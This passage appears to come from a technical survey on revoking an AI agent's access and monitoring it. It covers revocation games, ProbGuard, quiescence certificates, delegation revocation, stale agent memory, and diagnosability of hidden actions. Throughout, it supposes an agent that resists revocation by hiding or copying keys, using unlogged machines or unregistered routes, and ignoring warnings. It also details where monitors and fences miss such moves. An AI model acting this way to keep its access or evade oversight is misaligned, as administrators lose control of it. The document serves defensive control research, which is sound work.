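A right can leak if some sequence of commands makes it appear, no matter who issues them. The question therefore treats all parties as if they were cooperating. If "access" is the agent's right to log in to one server, the condition for leakage is

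⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ F access

The formula for persistent access instead concerns what the revoker can enforce alone, while the agent resists.

Access can leak without being persistent, for example if an agent can obtain a token that an administrator can delete in a second. Harrison and colleagues even count a right as leaked if the same command adds it and immediately deletes it, because a program could read a file in between. An agent can also have persistent access without any leak, if it starts with a key on a machine that the revoker cannot reach and never gains another right.

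The two questions also differ in whether the model includes trusted administrators. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for leaks, because a file's owner can always give access away, which would make almost every system count as unsafe. A revocation game must include the trusted administrator, because the result depends on what that administrator can do.

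The questions are the same when the revoker has no operations and h has no limit. Access is then persistent if the agent has it now or could gain it later through some sequence of events. Tripunitara and Li prove that it is undecidable whether a particular right can appear in the cell for a particular subject and object, so no algorithm can decide for every unbounded model whether access survives revocation.

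Fixed values of k and h avoid this. If the two sides take turns, the game lasts at most 2k + h steps, or 16 steps for k = 3 and h = 10. A verifier can search every sequence of moves if each side has finitely many options. But with 100 possible moves at each step there are 10³² sequences, so a decidable question may still take too much computation to answer in practice.

### Attack graphs

Security engineers usually want to know what an intruder could reach in one specific network. They can give a model checker a description of the network's machines, accounts, connections and known flaws, and use it to try to prove that an intruder can never control the backups. If an intruder can, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends with the intruder controlling the backups. An attack graph combines all such sequences into one diagram.

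For example, suppose an agent has an ordinary account on a web server. A flaw in the server lets it become administrator, and as administrator it can read a stored password that also works on the backup machine. The ordinary account can also open a shared folder that contains a key to the backup machine. The graph has two routes to the backup machine, so repairing the flaw is not enough. Engineers have to either repair the flaw and remove the key, or change what the backup machine accepts so that both routes fail.

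The number of complete network states grows exponentially with the number of machines, just as the number of subsets grows with the number of artifacts. With 200 machines that the intruder either controls or doesn't, there are about 10⁶⁰ states. A common simplification is to record separately whether the intruder controls each machine, which takes only 200 facts, and to assume that the intruder never loses control of a machine it has gained. This assumption is a sound over-approximation for computing what the intruder can reach, because it only gives the intruder more power.

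The simplification is useless for revocation because it makes every deletion ineffective. But an attack graph is still a good source of moves for the revocation game. Each route to the backup machine is a way the agent might restore its access after the revoker removes it, and a modeller working from memory could easily miss one.

### Adding probabilities

Revocation operations sometimes fail. A verifier can allow for this by computing, for each state s, the highest probability v(s, k) with which the revoker can be sure of ending access within k operations:

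v(s, k) = max over o of min over p of Σ p(s′) × v(s′, k − 1)

Here o is an operation, p is one of the distributions that the model allows for its result, and the sum runs over the states s′ that may follow once the agent's side has made its restorations. If the agent has several possible replies, the verifier also takes the lowest value over those. The value is 1 if access is already permanently gone, and 0 if no operations are left and access is not permanently gone.

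Suppose K is on a supplier's machine, and a request to delete it succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95. Deleting J or T always works. If the revoker starts with all three artifacts and has three operations, the first request must succeed, so the worst-case probability is 0.8. With four operations, the revoker can repeat one failed request:

v(all three, 4) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

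With five operations, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.992. If a specification counts access as persistent unless the revoker can end it with probability at least 0.99, this access is persistent with four operations but not with five. A modeller who used the optimistic value of 0.95 would get 0.9975 for four operations and wrongly conclude that the access is not persistent.

This calculation assumes that each request has at least a 0.8 chance of success even after earlier requests have failed. If the supplier refuses as a matter of policy in 20% of cases, repeating the request doesn't help, and the probability of success stays at 0.8 however large k is. The model then needs a variable for whether the supplier is refusing.

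### ProbGuard's learned Markov chains

The calculation also needs probabilities. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns them from records of an agent's behaviour. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and the stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, or about 17%.

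While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
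| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings were the better compromise here, since they cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% and preserved about 80% of the completed tasks. This depends on the agent heeding the warnings, and an agent trying to keep its access might ignore them.

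Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, where it warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on safe drives. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

With enough records, ProbGuard's estimate of the probability of staying safe has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true value. This statistical guarantee assumes that the agent's next abstract state depends only on the current one, and it does not cover errors from badly chosen predicates. For the household tasks, the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 records per model. Wang and colleagues used 30, so their results show that the monitor can be useful but lack this guarantee.

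A margin of 0.1 would also be too wide for many access problems, where people may care about a 1% chance of losing their records. Small samples also make the estimates unreliable for events that nobody has observed. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible. If an agent has been in a state 30 times, four next states are possible, and it has never gone on to create a key, ProbGuard estimates a 1/34 (about 3%) chance that it will do so next, a number that comes almost entirely from the imaginary observation.

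A learned chain has no opposing players either. It describes what the agent tended to do while people were collecting the records. If nobody tried to revoke the agent's access during that time, the records don't show how it would respond. To compute a worst-case revocation cost, a verifier still needs a list of the moves the agent could make, including those it has never made.

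## Establishing that a revocation has ended access

Even if a verifier has shown that deleting K, J and T in that order ends an agent's access in the model, administrators who make these deletions still need evidence that the access has ended on the real systems. They usually have receipts, such as a message confirming that a service has cancelled the agent's task, a record that its program has stopped, or a response confirming that its token no longer works. All of these can be accurate while something the agent set up earlier continues to act.

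### What each receipt leaves open

Zhu and Wang compare what common receipts establish with what may still happen afterwards:

| Receipt | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of cancellation | A service accepted the request to cancel a task, or tried to carry it out. | Subtasks, and actions that other services have already accepted |
| Process exit | One program has stopped. | Scheduled jobs, queued messages and credentials that the program left elsewhere |
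| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token. | Tokens derived from it, services that remember an earlier approval, and work already under way |
| One service's closing report | That service has finished or blocked all the work it knew about. | Messages on their way from another service |

Two protocols that many agents use, the Model Context Protocol for connecting to tools and Agent2Agent for communicating with other agents, treat cancellation as a request. This is reasonable, since a remote service may already have done something it cannot undo, but it means a confirmation does not prove that the work has stopped.

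Revoking a token can also fail to stop an action that the server has already accepted. Suppose an agent uses its token at 16:00 to schedule a payment for midnight, and the bank's server checks the token only when it accepts the instruction. If an administrator revokes the token at 17:00, the payment still goes out.

Zhu and Wang's main counterexample combines several receipts. It uses the worker program described earlier, which Alice and Bob have each independently authorised to place orders. Under Alice's permission, an agent puts a message in the worker's queue and reserves goods with a supplier. Alice then withdraws her permission. The administrators receive confirmation that the task is cancelled, revoke the agent's token and see its program exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the worker can turn the reservation into an order.

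The administrators need a procedure that stops everything that depends on Alice's permission and nothing that Bob's permission covers by itself.

### Retiring one source of authority

Zhu and Wang call the goal of their procedure root-scoped authorization quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as Alice's permission. The procedure reaches its goal when nothing can use that root for a new action at any service on an agreed list. It has five steps:

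1. Retire the root. A central ledger marks Alice's permission as retired and stops issuing or extending authority under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit.
2. Find what depends on the root. Every task, credential and queued message has a record of the permission it is using. A piece of work may switch to Bob's permission if that is sufficient by itself, but the switch cannot enlarge the work. Work that needed both permissions must stop.
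3. Block new uses. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action relying on the retired permission.
4. Account for work in transit. Each message between services has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded outcome: a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. Combine the results. Each service signs a certificate, and a verifier checks that the certificates concern the same retirement, cover the whole list and leave no message unaccounted for.

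Retiring the root does not stop work the agent has already started, so each service also needs a fence. Suppose the ledger retires Alice's permission at 14:00 and the supplier installs its fence at 14:03. The supplier rejects an order that arrives at 14:04, but an order it accepted at 14:02 stands. The supplier must provide a receipt showing that the 14:02 order came before the fence, and show that the order can't lead to further actions. Each service compares requests only with its own fence, so the services don't need synchronised clocks.

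Messages in transit need separate treatment because two services can be idle while work passes between them. Suppose the queue checks its outgoing messages just before it sends one, and the supplier checks its incoming messages just before that one arrives. Both checks find nothing, although an order is on its way. Comparing the number of messages sent and received would not reliably fix this, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

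The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every check succeeded.
- **Not quiescent** means that there is evidence of something that can still act under the retired permission, or of an action that a service accepted after its fence.
- **Indeterminate** means that there is no such evidence, but the evidence for quiescence is missing or inconsistent.

If the queue still holds a live message and the supplier is offline, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one known problem is enough. If the only difficulty is that the supplier never responds, the verdict stays "indeterminate" no matter how long people wait. Zhu and Wang show that no verifier can avoid this. When a service offers no way to inspect or block its work, and the work never expires, the service can look the same from outside whether or not an order is pending.

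"Quiescent" also means less than "stopped". The worker may be busy with Bob's orders, and the order from 14:02 still stands.

A fence could make access much easier to revoke in the example of T, J and K. If the server refuses everything that relies on the permission under which the agent obtained all three, people no longer have to delete them in the right order. J can still issue a new T, but the server refuses it because it depends on the same retired permission. The least revocation cost falls from three operations to one. The fence also stays in place without further work, as the revocation-survival definition requires. But if the server's records list tokens from J as the server's own rather than the agent's, the fence lets them through.

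### The proof and the tests

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. Probably the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the list includes every service and channel through which the retired permission could lead to an action. If the agent opened an account with a payment provider that nobody listed, that provider would have no fence. If all the listed services then supplied valid certificates, the verifier would return "quiescent" even though the agent could still make payments.

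The tests used a ledger stored in a local file and a separate worker process. All 17 cases had the outcome Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. These included the five runs described earlier, in which a scheduled action failed only when the receiving end had a fence. The fence also worked after the system restarted, and against a process that had loaded its records before the retirement. In two cases the evidence was incomplete, and the verdict was "indeterminate".

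A second program, written separately, checked the records of these runs. It accepted all 17 and rejected 44 altered versions. One altered version showed a message being sent after the retirement instead of before it. Zhu and Wang recalculated the digital fingerprints in each altered record, so the program could reject it only by detecting that the events made no sense, not by finding a mismatched fingerprint.

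These tests are good evidence that the program implements the design, but weak evidence that the design would work in a company, because the same researchers chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations. They also built every service in the test with a fence, which a real supplier may have no reason to add.

### Who loses authority when one delegation ends

The second step of the procedure requires knowing which agents depend on a withdrawn permission. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact answer for the case in which any one valid chain of delegation is sufficient. Let G be a graph with an arrow for each delegation, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that one can reach from the original authorities by following arrows. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

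lost(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

where ∖ means "without". This is everyone who was reachable before the withdrawal, minus everyone who still is. A computer needs only two searches of the graph, so the time grows in proportion to the graph's size.

Suppose a company authorises a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to a lookup agent, which delegates to an archive agent. If the company withdraws the delegation from scheduling to lookup, both searches find the same four agents, so no agent loses authority. The common alternative of revoking the lookup agent and everything below it would wrongly stop two agents that billing still authorises.

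Systems can also revoke too little. Suppose billing never delegated to lookup, and another company runs the archive agent. Withdrawing the same delegation should now end the authority of both lookup and archive. If the first company revokes access only for the agents in its own records, the archive agent keeps its access. For a specification that forbids persistent access, revoking too little is a more serious error than revoking too much.

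The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated jointly. If scheduling and billing both withdraw their delegations to lookup, neither withdrawal alone causes any agent to lose access, so combining the two separate results wrongly shows that none does. Removing both arrows before the formula's second search correctly shows that lookup and archive lose access. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. The error matters most in an emergency, when people are likely to revoke many permissions together.

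To test the alternatives, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, then simulated withdrawing a single delegation 1,960 times. Revoking the whole branch below the withdrawn delegation removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct answer crossed an organisational boundary. In 320 cases, an agent had another valid source of authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, while revoking the whole branch removed it in all of them.

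VERA's perfect score was expected, because its own formula defines the right answer. The alternatives' failure rates are more informative, although they come from workflows that the researchers designed. The problem also occurs outside those workflows. Liu and colleagues extracted graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and in the 18 without loops, revoking the branch gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of delegations.

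The formula does not apply where an agent needs two approvals at once. It also does not cover how notice of a withdrawal reaches the services that must act on it. If the archive agent's server hasn't yet received the notice, the agent is in lost(e) but can still read files.

### The history that a later revocation needs

An accurate list of who has access today is not enough to determine who should have access after the next revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two situations. In both, an organisation authorises agent 1, and agent 1 authorises agent 2 to export data. In the second, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Everyone has the same permissions in both situations, and the same agents can reach one another through delegation. If the organisation revokes agent 1's authorisation, agent 2 must lose the export permission in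 the first situation but keep it in the second.

A system therefore has to record who granted what to whom, including grants that currently make no difference. Choi and colleagues calculate how much it must record. Suppose the organisation authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one link in this chain, and adding any of them leaves everyone's access unchanged. But if people later revoke all the other grants to an agent, a shortcut can determine whether that agent keeps its access, so the system must record whether each shortcut was granted. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts, and about 35 trillion histories that give every agent the same access today but may require different decisions later.

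Forty-five yes-or-no entries take up almost no storage, so the main danger is that a system discards them because they seem redundant. The list of current permissions would be enough if nobody could revoke anything.

Whether access stays revoked also depends on the rules for reinstatement. Under one rule that Choi and colleagues analyse, when an agent loses its authority, its grants to others become dormant and may revive if it regains that authority. An administrator who reinstates agent 1 may therefore unintentionally restore agent 2's access. Under another rule, the system deletes those grants immediately. If a model uses the wrong rule, an analyst may wrongly conclude from it that access will stay absent for the next h steps.

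Language models seem poor at keeping such records. Choi and colleagues built pairs of synthetic cases that differed only in their history and required opposite answers. They counted a pair as solved only if the model answered both cases correctly. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history, but none when given a summary of at most 256 tokens (fragments of words). The summaries caused the failure because they were identical within each pair.

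In a separate test, two smaller models had to maintain their own records as events arrived. Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 4 solved 61. Given the correct records instead, they solved 94 and 88. The correct records would have fitted in the space the models had, so lack of space does not explain the difference.

This suggests keeping the records outside the model and checking every action against them. In 128 cases where nothing enforced the rules, a Qwen agent attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In another 128 cases, a program checked each proposed action against a trusted ledger. The agent still attempted eight unauthorised actions, but none took effect.

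### Refusing old authority when an agent tries to use it

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same principle to permissions that should end partway through a task. It describes PORTICO, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Suppose the agent is changing one file and finds that it must also edit a second. It requests access, and if the task's written rules allow this, PORTICO issues a handle that works only for that file and that part of the task. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent's own claim that its work is complete or unfinished cannot end or prolong the permission, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself.

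For comparison, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one experiment. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission in those runs, PORTICO refused every time and the comparison version allowed it every time. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write to a file with an old handle, PORTICO blocked all six and the comparison version blocked none.

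The comparison version leaves old permissions valid by design, so it is unsurprising that it accepted them. The more useful result is that withdrawing permissions did not reduce success in those ten runs. It did reduce success in other tests, where agents finished all 42 combinations of task and model when permissions lasted for the whole task, but only 31 under PORTICO. Some permissions ended too early, and some agents did not ask for new ones.

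PORTICO also needs something like Zhu and Wang's fence. If the permission ends just after PORTICO approves an action, the action may still go ahead unless PORTICO checks again immediately before the action takes effect. The tests avoided this problem by handling requests one at a time.

Revocation can also fail because a system records it and then ignores the record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store facts for agents to look up later. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that one reviewer may approve a software release and a newer rule that forbids this. Where a system allowed it, they marked the old policy as revoked themselves:

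| System | What happened to the revoked policy |
|---|---|
| Graphiti | The system kept it and returned it ahead of the replacement. |
| mem0 | The system kept it but withheld it by default. With one setting changed, it returned the policy ahead of the replacement. |
| langmem, cognee | The systems deleted it. |
| Zep | The testers could not mark it themselves. When Zep detected the change from ordinary text, it returned the old policy without showing that it was revoked. |

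The systems were less reliable when they had to detect the change from ordinary text. Langmem, cognee and mem0 recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti recorded it in four, and Zep in six.

Shen and colleagues then gave the returned facts to nine language models. When the facts came from Graphiti or the altered version of mem0, the models chose the action that the new policy prohibited in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). In one scenario, the revoked record was an instruction to grant access, and the models granted it in 115 of 180 trials. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which facts were outdated. When the researchers filtered out revoked records before the models saw them, the rate fell to zero.

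These records are policies and instructions, not keys, so an agent that reads one gains no technical access from it. But if a company lets an agent decide who may log in, the agent can give somebody access again by following a revoked instruction in its memory. A model of that company should include the agent's memory among the places from which access can return.

### Access through routes that nobody registered

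An agent that repaired a server under a now-retired permission may still have access to the server, even if the verdict for that permission is "quiescent". The fence stops only what relies on the retired permission, so the agent may still have access under someone else's, such as an employee's. It may also find a flaw in the server's software that lets it in without any permission. Both count as access under the revocation-survival definition.

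The experiments do not measure how often an agent would find such a route. Santos-Grueiro assumes that every action passes through PORTICO, Zhu and Wang assume a complete list of services, and Liu and colleagues' formula covers only the delegations and withdrawals that a verifier has seen. Their results support the claim that people can withdraw recorded authority precisely and confirm the withdrawal, if the services check authority at each action. Most of the tests are small, and the systems' builders ran them.

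A "quiescent" verdict is still useful against an agent that looks for new routes, because it narrows down the explanations if the agent logs in again. Either the records were incomplete or the agent has another source of access, and investigators can stop looking for leftover work under the retired permission. But they can conclude this only if someone can see the login and tell that it was the agent's.

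## Actions that the monitor cannot observe

A verifier that checks a plan in advance can read every variable in its model, but a monitor that evaluates a predicate while the system runs has only the logs and other recorded data. If an agent copies a key to a machine that keeps no logs, the monitor receives the same data as if the agent had done nothing. The monitor must therefore account for every system state consistent with the observations so far.

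### Compatible states

An observation function, obs, maps each state to what the monitor records in that state. Suppose token T and job J are on a server and key K is on one of ten other machines, but the administrators don't know which. A state specifies where K is, or that K is gone, and whether J and T exist. The monitor can observe J and T but not K, so obs has the same value in all ten possible starting states.

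The set of compatible states, B, contains every state that the system could have reached by some trace with the same observations. After the administrators perform an operation a and the monitor makes a new observation o, the monitor updates B in two steps:

1. Apply a to every state in B, followed by every action that the agent's side could take next, including hidden actions and doing nothing.
2. Discard every resulting state that contradicts o.

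In symbols, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : obs(s′) = o, and s′ ∈ next(s, a) for some s ∈ B}

where next(s, a) is the set of states that may follow s after the operation. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that this rule gives exactly the states compatible with the whole history, so the monitor can store B and discard old observations.

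Suppose K cannot move. B starts with ten states, one for each machine. If the administrators rebuild machine 1, the state with K on machine 1 becomes a state in which K is gone, and the other nine don't change. J and T still exist in all ten, so the observation rules out none of them. If the administrators then delete J and it reappears, K must still exist, which leaves nine states. If J doesn't reappear, and the model assumes that the agent always recreates J as soon as it can, K must be gone. If the model allows the agent to wait, K could still exist, so all ten states remain.

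The update must include every hidden action. If the modeller forgets that the agent can copy K, B may omit the true state and the monitor may return a wrong verdict. Including an action that the agent can't perform makes B larger, which leaves more questions open but cannot produce a wrong verdict.

According to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019), each update takes polynomial time, while computing all the possible sets in advance takes exponential time. A model with only 100 states has about 10³⁰ sets of states.

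### Three verdicts

The monitor's verdict on a state predicate P depends on how many states in B satisfy it:

- If P is true in all of them, the verdict is "holds".
- If P is true in none of them, the verdict is "does not hold".
- If P is true in some but not all of them, the verdict is "unsettled".

Let P be "K still exists", and suppose again that K cannot move and the administrators rebuild the ten machines one at a time. The verdict is "holds" at the start, "unsettled" after each of the first nine rebuilds and "does not hold" after the tenth. "Unsettled" has the same role as the "indeterminate" verdict in Zhu and Wang's verifier, which returns it when service providers' certificates are incomplete.

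A standard monitor treats anything missing from its record as false, so it can reach a definite verdict that is wrong. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives examples of this and proposes separate symbols for "known to be true" and "known to be false". If the record contains neither symbol for a fact that matters, the verdict is inconclusive. In a specification about access, this distinguishes "the agent did not copy the key" from "the log has no entry about copying the key".

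B can also become empty. Suppose the administrators have rebuilt all ten machines and deleted J, and J then reappears. No state in the model fits this observation, so the model must be wrong. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) assigns a separate verdict to such contradictions. A definite verdict about a whole trace can change only if a later observation contradicts the model's assumptions.

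### Revocation without knowing the true state

Persistent access is a strategic predicate, and evaluating it separately in each compatible state gives a misleading result. In each of the ten starting states, three operations would remove access: rebuilding the machine that has K, deleting J and deleting T. Under the revocation-survival definition, access is therefore not persistent for k = 3 in any state in B, and the monitor returns "does not hold". But the administrators cannot act on this result, because they don't know which machine to rebuild.

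Let ends(r, s) be true if the revoker's strategy r ends access from state s within k operations, whatever the agent does. The monitor has checked that each state has some strategy that works:

∀s ∈ B ∃r ends(r, s)

The administrators need a single strategy that works from every state they might be in:

∃r ∀s ∈ B ends(r, s)

This strategy must choose the same operation whenever the observations have been the same. If K cannot move, the administrators can rebuild all ten machines and then delete J and T, which takes twelve operations. No strategy with fewer operations is certain to work, because if the administrators rebuild only nine machines, K may be on the tenth, and an agent that leaves K unused gives them no sign of it. J and T are on the server, so deleting them takes two more operations. For any k from 3 to 11, an agent would pass the state-by-state check even though the administrators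 cannot be sure of ending its access.

Now suppose K can copy itself to other machines between the administrators' operations. By the time they rebuild machine 1, K may be on all ten, and the copy on machine 2 can then restore the one on machine 1. B always includes a state in which every machine has K, so rebuilding the machines one at a time cannot guarantee that K is removed, however long the administrators continue.

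Mathematicians study a similar problem as a search for an invisible fugitive on a graph. In *Searching the Nodes of a Graph* (2009), the fugitive is arbitrarily fast and always knows where the searchers are. A node is "dirty" if the fugitive could be there, and a cleared node becomes dirty again if the searchers leave an open path to it from a dirty node. The searchers succeed when no dirty nodes remain. *Network Decontamination with a Single Agent* (2013) considers a version in which a cleared node cannot become dirty again for a fixed time after the agent leaves.

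Administrators can create such immunity by keeping each rebuilt machine off the network until they have rebuilt all ten. K can then copy itself only among the machines they have not yet rebuilt, and twelve operations are enough again. Immunity lasting only five operations would fail, because machine 1 would become vulnerable while K could still be on the last few machines.

If K can move but is never on more than one machine at a time, no fixed order of rebuilding is certain to catch it. The administrators can do better by choosing machines at random, as in the earlier two-machine example. If the agent can't predict their choices, K has a 0.9⁴⁴ chance (just under 1%) of surviving 44 rebuilds. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which, likewise, no strategy is certain to win but random choices eventually win with probability 1.

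| What K can do | What the administrators can do | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | Rebuild the right machine, because they know where K is | 3 |
| Stay where it is | Rebuild one machine at a time | 12 |
| Move, without leaving a copy | Rebuild a random machine each time | 46 for a 99% chance, no number for certainty |
| Copy itself | Rebuild one machine at a time | No number is enough |
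| Copy itself | Rebuild one machine at a time and keep it off the network | 12 |
| Copy itself | Rebuild all ten machines in one operation | 3 |

### The cost of solving games with hidden moves

Backward induction takes time proportional to the number of states and moves when the revoker sees everything. If some moves are hidden, the verifier has to work with sets of states compatible with what the revoker has observed, and a model with 1,000 states has about 10³⁰¹ such sets. Chatterjee and colleagues report that deciding whether a player with incomplete information can reach a goal is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some games.

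Their algorithm reduces the work by storing only the largest sets of states from which the player can win, since a strategy that succeeds from every state in a set also succeeds from every state in any subset. Once the verifier knows that twelve operations are enough when K could be on any of ten machines, it needn't check the case in which K could be on only three of them. This can save a lot of time on particular models but doesn't change the worst case.

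Administrators also need to remember more when an artifact is hidden. In the earlier example, where none were hidden, they could look up the next deletion in a table using only the artifacts that currently exist. When K is hidden on one of ten machines, J and T look the same before the first rebuild as before the last, so the administrators must record which machines they have already rebuilt.

If the administrators can see nothing, they need a fixed list of operations that works from every possible state. The twelve operations in the example are such a list, since none depends on the result of another. For models in which every operation has exactly one result, computer scientists study sequences that lead from every state to the same final state. *Robust Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2014) reports that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a sequence exists.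 Computer scientists conjecture that the shortest one has at most (n − 1)² operations for a model with n states, or 9,801 for 100 states. If an agent can choose its replies, an operation can have more than one result, and versions of the problem that allow this are much harder or even undecidable.

The worst case is two administrators who see different logs and cannot share them. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, note that no algorithm can decide in general whether two players with partial observation can together defeat a third. If the administrators can pool their logs before every operation, the verifier can treat them as one revoker, which avoids this problem.

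### Whether a hidden event will come to light

An unsettled verdict is less worrying if later observations are sure to settle it. Engineers study when this holds for discrete-event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as a valve failing or an agent copying a key. Under the standard definition, from Sampath and colleagues (1995), a hidden event is diagnosable if, once it has occurred, the monitor can infer it from its observations within a bounded delay, whatever happens next.

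Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives four abstract systems that show what the definition requires. Here they are as four servers, on each of which an agent may secretly copy a key:

| What the hourly log shows | Is the copying diagnosable? |
|---|---|
| The new key appears in an inventory two hours later. | Yes, with a delay of two hours |
| Nothing ever changes. | No |
| The usual entry is missing for the hour in which the agent copied the key. | Yes, with no delay |
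| An entry appears when the agent uses the key, which it will certainly do, but at a time of its choosing. | No, because no bound on the delay exists |

On the server with the missing entry, the copying leaves no record, but the monitor can infer it from the gap. This works only if nothing else can cause a gap and the monitor can determine when an entry is due. On the server that records only the key's use, people will certainly find out eventually, but perhaps too late. For the discovery to protect them, the delay before they find out plus the time their fallback takes must fit within the precursor's lead time.

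There is a simple test for diagnosability. As Bollig proves, a monitor can fail to detect the event within D steps exactly when the model allows two traces with these properties:

- The event occurs at some step n on one trace.
- It does not occur on the other trace at any step up to n + D.
- The observations on both traces are identical up to step n + D.

On the server where nothing ever changes, a trace with copying and a trace without it meet these conditions for every D. On the server with the inventory, the two traces meet them for D = 1 but not for D = 2.

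A computer can search for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side and keeping only the combinations whose observations agree. The search takes polynomial time because it only examines pairs of states. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs, compared with about 10³⁰¹ sets of states. Checking whether a monitor will eventually detect a hidden event is therefore much easier than working out in general how to respond to it.

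The usual form of this test assumes that the system never halts and that hidden activity cannot continue forever without an observable event. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) shows that two standard versions usually fail without these assumptions. An agent that can work indefinitely on an unlogged machine violates the second assumption, so a verifier needs a version of the test that does not require it. Late logs are easier to handle. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) adds a delay value to each state that the monitor tracks and finds that the complexity remains similar.

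If a single monitor can detect an event within D steps, it can also confirm the event's absence after a delay. When no copying has occurred, for example, the monitor can establish that none had occurred up to D steps ago. Bollig shows that this does not hold for several monitors that don't share observations. Even if at least one of them will detect any copy the agent makes of a key, it is possible that none can ever confirm that the agent has made no copies.

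Predicting the event would be better still. Yin defines an event as predictable if, before it can occur, the observations always show that it is bound to happen within finitely many steps. This definition suits failures such as a part wearing out. An agent that can always decide not to copy a key is never bound to copy it, so a monitor may detect the copying but cannot predict it in this sense.

### Monitorability promises less

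In three-valued temporal logic, the similar term "monitorability" refers to a weaker property than diagnosability. A formula is monitorable if, after any sequence of observations, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Diagnosability requires every continuation to reveal the event within a fixed delay.

Suppose an audit is the only way to discover that keys on a server have been copied, and nobody has to run one. The formula "the agent never copies a key" is monitorable, because at any point the agent could still copy a key and an audit could then expose it. But the copying is not diagnosable, because the audit may never happen. Someone told that the specification is monitorable may therefore wrongly conclude that a monitor will catch violations.

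A formula can also be unmonitorable when nothing is hidden. An earlier example used G F valid, which means that at every moment, the agent has a valid token then or at some later time. Any finite log could continue in ways that make this true or false, so no monitor can settle it without further knowledge of the system. Bollig calls a sequence of observations "ugly" if no further observations can settle the formula. A time limit solves the problem here, since a complete log can show whether the agent had a valid token at least once on each of the next ten days.

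### Responding to an unsettled verdict

People can respond to an unsettled verdict by blocking the agent, letting it continue, adding a sensor or estimating the probability that the predicate holds.

Blocking is the cautious choice, but it also stops harmless work. If the hidden event is not diagnosable, the monitor may never reach a verdict, so the agent may stay blocked permanently. In the customer-transaction study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, agents subject to such checks rarely finished a task safely and correctly. Blocking new actions also does not remove a key that the agent has already hidden.

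Letting the agent continue keeps it useful and is reasonable if the event is diagnosable soon enough for the fallback to work. Otherwise, people accept that the agent may already have access they can't remove, and a specification that permits this does not rule out the precursor.

A sensor makes more of the state observable. Yin describes research on choosing which events to observe so that a system becomes diagnosable, and on turning sensors on only when earlier observations make them necessary. In the ten-machine example, if K cannot move, a scan that reveals its location cuts the guaranteed number of operations from twelve to four, including the scan. A log of each use of K does not reduce the number in the worst case, because the agent can leave K unused until the administrators have finished.

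Sensors cost money and can reduce privacy. A sensor that reveals every copied file may expose an employee's confidential work along with the agent's keys. Bollig describes opacity as the dual of diagnosability. Opacity requires that an observer can never be sure that a secret event has occurred.

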